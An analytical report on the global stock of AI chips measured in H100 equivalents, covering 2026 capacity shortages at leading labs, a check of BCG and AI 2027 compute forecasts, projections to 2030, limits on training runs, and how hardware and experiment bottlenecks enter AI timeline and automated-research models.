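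SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Neither company has confirmed this. Those chips equal only about 4% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach $3.1 billion a month in December, so giving up the H200s could simply mean it is moving to newer hardware.

Evidence of spare capacity at smaller companies is stronger. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were trying to pass servers they had rented on to others. Some of the year's apparent demand may therefore have come from companies reserving more chips than they needed.

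### A shortage at a given price

AI providers can impose quotas even when the world has enough chips, because most subscriptions charge a flat fee. Heim explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which was not true of earlier internet services. At $20 a month, heavy users may want more tokens than the provider can profitably supply. The provider could raise the price until demand fell, but Heim thinks AI companies currently prefer quotas so that everyone can keep using their products.

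Providers can also move users to smaller models. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to a fast model, and Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model the default. Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT's Instant model don't count towards OpenAI's combined limit, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. This fits Epoch AI's finding that capacity is ample for short requests. People who ask short questions may never notice a shortage that interrupts a programmer's work several times a day.

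Labs could also serve customers with the chips they use for research and development, which account for about 60% of their computing power according to reports that Heim cites. A lab that keeps its quotas instead is choosing future products over present sales.

Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and November while B200 rents rose 48%, so token prices alone would not have shown that chips had become more expensive to rent. More efficient models or stronger competition could explain why token prices fell despite higher rents.

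The 2026 evidence therefore points more to a shortage of computing capacity at the leading labs, at the prices they chose to charge, than to a worldwide shortage of chips.

### The BCG forecast for 2028

Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) forecast in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* that generative AI inference would need only about 34% of the world's data-centre AI computing power by 2028. They published the forecast with the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank. To test whether demand could exceed supply, they combined demand assumptions they considered aggressive with moderate supply assumptions.

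They assumed that 20% of small and medium-sized businesses and 30% of large ones would make substantial use of generative AI by 2028. They also assumed that each employee of those businesses would have one AI agent task running per day. The table compares some of their other assumptions with later evidence.

| | Assumed for 2028 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per agent task | 2 million a day | Meta's employees averaged about 24 million tokens a day each in one month |
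| Parameters used per token | 3 trillion for agents, 5 trillion for people | 32 billion for Kimi K2.6 and 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| World demand | At most about 10 billion tokens a second | About 5 billion by May 2026, growing tenfold a year |
| World supply | About 130 million H100e | About 53 million projected for the end of 2026 |

The last two assumptions are conversions from the paper's totals for the year, which are about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP of demand and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP of supply. (These rounded totals give a share of 50% rather than 34%, though rounding could explain much of the difference.) Dividing demand by 6 trillion FLOP per token gives about 10 billion tokens a second. For supply, the paper assumes that chips achieve 50% of their rated speed.

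The supply assumption looks reasonable. Even if yearly sales stayed at the level projected for 2026, chipmakers would have sold about 119 million H100e by the end of 2028.

The paper's demand assumptions contain two large errors, one that understates demand and one that overstates it. If token use kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach 500 billion tokens a second by early 2028, about 50 times the paper's figure. But Kimi K2.6 uses about one-ninetieth as many parameters per token as the paper assumed for agents. The 34% estimate could therefore turn out roughly right despite these errors.

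More seriously, the forecast leaves out training and research. If these took as much computing power as inference, as they did at OpenAI in 2025, the total would be 68%. A yearly world average is also a poor guide to whether a particular lab will run short at busy times. Azhar and colleagues advised businesses to prepare for computing that was "orders-of-magnitude more affordable", but renting an H100 cost more in October 2026 than in January. They did warn that electricity could become scarce before chips did.

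### Limits other than computing power

Many people who could use AI don't use it much. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only about 47% of software developers used AI daily, even though programming is one of the tasks AI does best. That share has probably risen since, but the survey shows that people can take years to start using a capable, widely available tool regularly.

Regulation can stop people from using chips that already exist. New American rules block Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. SemiAnalysis expects this to make more chips available in the United States. Some of November's spare capacity may therefore exist because customers were no longer allowed to rent it, rather than because they already had enough computing power.

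Unreliable answers also limit the work that people can hand over to AI. In the KAIST experiments with Llama 3.1 70B, even an agent that explored several solutions at once failed on almost a fifth of the problems. Newer models do better, but a business may still need a person to check every result where mistakes are expensive.

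## Forecasting the stock and using it in AI timelines

AI chip makers will probably have sold about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. To project the total further, forecasters estimate how many more chips factories will make each year and how much better those chips will be:

growth in yearly sales = growth in chip production × growth in performance per chip

Forecasters add each year's hardware sales to the existing total. The result matters for predictions of when AI could do most human work, because hardware limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run.

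### More chips and better chips

In his compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean measures production by the area of silicon and performance by speed per unit of area, because makers speed up their chips partly by making them bigger. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to have 2.4 times as much silicon as an H100 and to be six times as fast. Speed per unit of area would therefore rise 2.5 times in three years, or by a factor of about 1.35 a year. The speed of a whole chip has risen faster, by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Multiplying this whole-chip growth by the growth in the area of silicon produced would count the extra silicon in each chip twice.

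Dean's forecast treats packaging and memory as the main limits on production growth. He expected the capacity for each to double every year, but lowered this to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to package and use taller stacks of memory. Logic wafers were less of a limit at first, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023 and Dean expected them to use no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, he thought a shortage of wafers would slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Memory did become scarce, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

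Buyers also need money and electricity. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $770 billion that year and exceed $1 trillion in 2027 if the trend continued. The same month, Epoch AI projected that this spending would exceed the cash from the companies' operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings. In August, a study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier labs.

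Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power because leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If chip sales, measured in H100e, grow 2.5-fold in a year, the power needed for that year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold.

### How AI 2027's forecast has done

Dean estimated in April 2025 that the world had 10 million H100e and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. He combined production growth of 1.65-fold a year with performance growth of 1.35-fold a year to get about 2.2-fold, which he rounded to 2.25. Epoch AI had estimated a similar rate in February 2025, finding that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

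Dean forecasts chip production, so the right comparison is with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 rather than the 12 to 16 million in operation. His definition of an AI chip, applied strictly, would exclude the H20 and the TPU v5e, but these account for only about 0.7 million H100e of Epoch AI's total.

The unit makes more difference. Dean uses total processing performance (TPP), which counts a GB300 as 3.8 H100e instead of 2.5, and by the end of 2025 the GB300 was the best-selling chip by value. Epoch AI has published spending and TPP per dollar for each major chip, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Those figures allow a recount in Dean's unit:

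H100e by TPP = spending × relative performance per dollar ÷ $26,000

| Million H100e | Dean | Epoch AI, by 8-bit speed | Recount by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Sold in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Sold in 2025 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Total at end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 22 |

Measured in his own unit, Dean's forecast was about 30% too low for 2025 sales and about 18% too low for the total stock. The total was closer because his starting stock was too high. He put it at 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, compared with 1.6 million in Epoch AI's data. Their figures for Nvidia's 2023 sales are close, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million. But Dean assumed that other makers, mainly Google, had sold another 0.8 million, while Epoch AI's data includes about 0.2 million for Google and doesn't cover the others. Dean also allowed about 2 million for earlier years, while Epoch AI's data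 starts in 2022.

Sales beat the forecast in 2025 because companies spent more, and got more for each dollar, than Dean expected. Dean forecast that spending on AI data centres would rise 48% and that the cost of an H100e would fall from $40,000 to $25,000, which would give buyers 60% more computing power per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, spending on chips rose 63%, and the average dollar bought 91% more performance than in 2024. The comparison is inexact because Dean's costs include the data centre, while Epoch AI's spending figure covers only chips.

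The forecast also looks too low for the next two years. Dean expected 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, which is below the plausible range of 44 to 61 million. If the total is 53 million then, sales in 2027 would need to be only 1.4 times those of 2026 for the total to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, as Dean forecast.

Dean's forecast for electricity was further off. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025. Business Today cites 29.6 GW from Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW for all chips sold. Even if the true figure was nearer 25 GW, his forecast was 40% too low. He had allowed about 750 watts per H100e for the chip and all supporting equipment, half of what the 30 GW estimate implies.

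### A projection to 2030

The next table extends the count from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, using three assumptions about yearly sales:

- **Flat spending:** buyers spend the same amount every year, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before.
- **Slowing growth:** sales grow 2.2-fold in 2027, in line with recent spending and price trends. They then grow 1.7-fold a year, from Dean's 1.25-fold growth in production after 2027 and 1.35-fold improvement in chips.
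- **Continued trend:** sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Case | End of 2027 (million H100e) | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Hyperscalers' capital spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 96 | 150 | 320 | $0.8 trillion |
| Slowing growth | 130 | 250 | 820 | $1.7–2.9 trillion |
| Continued trend | 140 | 340 | 2,100 | $6–11 trillion |

The spending column starts from $770 billion in 2026. Its ranges reflect two estimates of the annual growth in computing power per dollar, 30% and 49%.

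The trend looks unlikely to continue until 2030. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so continuing the trend would cost roughly 6–11% of today's output. Supplying enough electricity would also be hard. If sites need 1.1 kW per H100e for chips sold in 2026, and this falls in line with the 40% yearly gain in efficiency, all the chips sold by the end of 2030 would need about 800 GW. That equals 60% of the total US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027. The slowing case would need about 380 GW, which is still a lot to build in four years.

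Slowing growth therefore seems the most plausible of the three, though the stock could end up well above or below 820 million H100e. Retirements add little to this uncertainty. If owners scrapped every chip sold before 2027, the total would fall by 17% with flat spending and by 6% with slowing growth.

Satariano and colleagues project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, based on a doubling every nine months. But Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time describes the computing power of newly sold chips. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is faster. If the 200 million figure is read as H100e, it falls between the flat and slowing cases.

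### How long the labs can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the stock by taking a larger share of it. Together they used about 18% of the chips running at the end of 2025. Their future share depends on the ratio of the two growth rates:

share after *t* years = starting share × (labs' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)ᵗ

In an example from Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about 2.5 years and passes 80% within five.

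The world's stock has since grown about 2.6-fold a year, more slowly than in that example. If the labs still quadrupled their computing power each year, their share of the stock would pass 80% in just over three years. Their growth would probably have to slow sooner, because Google and Meta have strong reasons to keep many of their chips for their own products. If the labs could get no more than half the stock, they would reach that limit in about two years.

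Their plans for 2026 are consistent with such rapid growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, three times as much as in 2025 and more than the $40 billion Dean had projected. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. At about 0.95 kW per H100e, that would be 11 to 13 million H100e combined, or between 25% and 38% of the chips likely to be running by then.

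Once the labs can't take a larger share of the world's supply of computing power, their own computing power can grow only as fast as that supply. To keep quadrupling it each year, they would need the industry's sales of computing power to quadruple too. Even if each dollar bought 30–49% more computing power every year, spending would have to grow about threefold annually, from $1 trillion to $7–9 trillion in two years. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

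Without such an acceleration, the labs' growth would slow but not stop. New chips would still add to the stock even if spending stayed flat, and researchers could keep improving their models with the hardware they had.

### The largest possible training run

The stock also limits how much computation can go into one model. If all 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 had trained a single model for 90 days, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the total would have been:

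16 million × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is 100 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which it listed as the largest known training run. Labs rarely publish these figures, so later models may have used more. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the limit.

No company could assemble all those chips, and a single run also works best on chips with fast links between them. More realistic limits are much lower:

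| Hardware used for 90 days | Million H100e | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips running at end of 2025 | 16 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet at end of 2025 | 1.74 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 11 |
| OpenAI's Abilene site in late 2026 | 1.02 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 |

The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That pace will be hard to sustain, because four more years of it would put over 100 million H100e on one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which extrapolated from a longer period, projected that the leading system of 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

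Training runs have grown faster than the stock. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued and the largest runs started at a hundredth of the limit set by the stock, they would reach it in about seven years if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, or a little over four if it grew 1.7-fold. Labs would have to slow the growth of their training runs sooner, since they also need chips to serve customers.

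### Where hardware enters timeline models

Most models of AI timelines based on computing power use "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP in a training run by the efficiency of its algorithms. An AI system trained with twice the FLOP, or with algorithms that need half as many FLOP for the same performance, has twice the effective compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, algorithmic efficiency nearly triples each year.

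This example shows how the hardware forecast affects the date when AI can do most remote work. It assumes that such AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest model, a number invented for illustration. Every row also assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in training FLOP | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a 1,000-fold increase | Years to a million-fold increase |
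|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (trend since 2020) | 15-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 2.5-fold (no faster than chip sales) | 7.5-fold | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| None | 3-fold | 6.3 | 12.6 |

Halving the yearly growth in training FLOP delays reaching the target by less than a year if the gap is 1,000-fold, and by almost two years if it is a million-fold. The size of the gap, which nobody knows, matters more, because closing a million-fold gap takes 2.5 to 3.5 years longer than closing a 1,000-fold one at those growth rates. Stopping the growth in training FLOP altogether would have a still larger effect, adding almost four years for a 1,000-fold gap and about seven and a half for a million-fold one.

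In Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written at Open Philanthropy, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. The hardware available to run the finished models determines how many AI workers do those tasks. Some of these workers improve chips and algorithms, which makes the next training run larger.

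Davidson's central guess was that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s. That is 20 million times the 90-day limit for all the chips running at the end of 2025, so in his model, full automation comes only after years of progress in both hardware and algorithms. Because AI workers speed up that progress, his central estimate was only about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

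The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, released a newer model in December 2025. It covers a leading developer rather than the whole world, and divides that company's hardware among training, running AI programmers, and experiments. The world's stock affects the model's results by limiting how much hardware a leading developer can get. Anyone who forecasts fast growth for such a company into the 2030s therefore has to explain where its chips will come from once its share of the world's stock stops rising.

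### Would a shortage of experiments slow automated research?

Developers test new ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI systems took over the thinking and programming, a lab could soon have a hundred times as much research labour with almost the same number of chips. Whether its progress would speed up a hundredfold or hardly at all depends on how well extra labour can replace experiments.

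Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula:

progress = (½Lʳ + ½Hʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

*L* is research labour and *H* is hardware for experiments, both relative to today. The equal weights are chosen for simplicity. With hardware fixed at *H* = 1, the result varies enormously:

| Elasticity σ | Speed of progress with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
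|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour replaces hardware poorly) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (labour replaces hardware well) | 30 | 2,600 |

When σ is below 1, progress can never exceed a fixed multiple of today's speed unless hardware grows too. Forecasts of AI progress would then depend largely on the forecast of the stock, even for the period after AI had taken over the research.

OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, according to media reports cited in *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. This suggests that experiments matter a great deal, because a lab that could easily replace them with cleverer researchers would have less reason to buy so many chips. But this evidence reflects today's prices, with human researchers scarce and expensive. Labs might combine researchers and chips differently if they had millions of cheap AI researchers.

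Research on past progress also supports the sceptics. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the efficiency gains that others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gains they could explain grew with model size. If future improvements also help mainly at large scale, AI researchers can't find them with small experiments alone.

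Davidson disagrees in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that a very large and capable AI workforce could choose experiments better, run them at smaller scale and find more efficient ways to run them. He also doubts that estimates of σ from other industries, where machines and labour are often poor substitutes for each other, apply to AI research.

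The most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research produced evidence for both sides. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power replace each other well. When they accounted for the rising cost of experiments on frontier-sized models, they found that the two replace each other poorly. The data can't show which version is right, because they cover only four labs and no period in which labour grew enormously while hardware stayed fixed.

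Dean accepts that experiments are a bottleneck but still forecasts a huge acceleration of AI research. In his forecast, the leading company uses only 6% of its chips to run AI researchers, because more researchers would lack the hardware to test their ideas. The share of its computing power used for experiments rises from 14% in early 2027 to 35% at the end of the year. Because the company's total computing power also grows, the hardware for experiments increases about fivefold, from 1 to 5.3 million H100e. Over the same period, the speed-up of AI research rises 500-fold, from 4-fold to 2,000-fold. The company must therefore learn about 90 times as much from each unit of hardware, which is possible only if labour can replace experiments very well.

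Raising the share for experiments may also be harder than Dean assumed. He put OpenAI's 2024 share at 4%, which leaves much room for growth. The media reports put it at more than half, although that figure may include work he lists separately, such as generating training data.

Better evidence on whether experiments limit algorithmic progress may come soon. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The lab's hardware is growing far more slowly. If algorithms aren't improving noticeably faster after a year or two of such growth in agent use, experiments are probably the bottleneck, unless the agents' work turns out to be of little use.

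### Efficiency gains and the fixed limit

The main objection to limits based on hardware is that software keeps improving, so an estimate of how much AI the chips can run soon becomes outdated.

How quickly this happens is uncertain, partly because the available estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Change per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Total 8-bit speed of all chips sold, to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold rise | Hardware only |
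| Computation to train a model of fixed ability (2024) | 1.8- to 5.3-fold fall | Algorithms only |
| Price of running a model of fixed ability (2025) | 9- to 900-fold fall | Algorithms, chip prices, utilisation and profit margins |
| The same price, across five benchmarks (2026) | 13-fold fall | Algorithms, chip prices, utilisation and profit margins |

Epoch AI's 9- to 900-fold range depends on which level of ability one chooses. The largest figures are a poor guide to computation, because a new provider can suddenly cut its price without using fewer operations.

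To estimate the effect of software, one can remove the improvement in hardware from the 13-fold fall in price. Chips gave buyers about 49% more performance per dollar each year, which leaves a fall of about ninefold. Lower profit margins may explain part of this, so the computation per task probably fell by less. A software improvement of three- to ninefold a year seems reasonable, and the lower end is close to the estimate for training.

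With hardware also growing 2.6-fold a year, the world's capacity for work of a fixed difficulty would grow 8- to 23-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 30–46% of that growth. This supports the objection that a count made for one model soon becomes far too low for other models of the same ability. But if chip sales stopped, capacity would grow only three- to ninefold a year.

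Efficiency also multiplies the value of hardware instead of replacing it. Once a better algorithm becomes widely known, a company with twice as many chips as its rival can still do about twice as much work. If the sceptics are right about experiments, labs with less hardware would also find fewer improvements.

As models improve, people also give them longer and harder tasks, which can use up the savings. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, whose estimates Bogaart and colleagues summarise, found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply for one fixed model was growing only three- to fourfold. The price per token for a given level of ability can fall sharply while the newest models remain scarce.

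A hardware limit is therefore most useful for work at the frontier, and less useful for tasks a frontier model could already do a year or two ago. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, ordinary users would move to smaller models that soon match today's best. These users would get each new ability somewhat later. An organisation that needs the most capable model available would have to pay more or wait for hardware.
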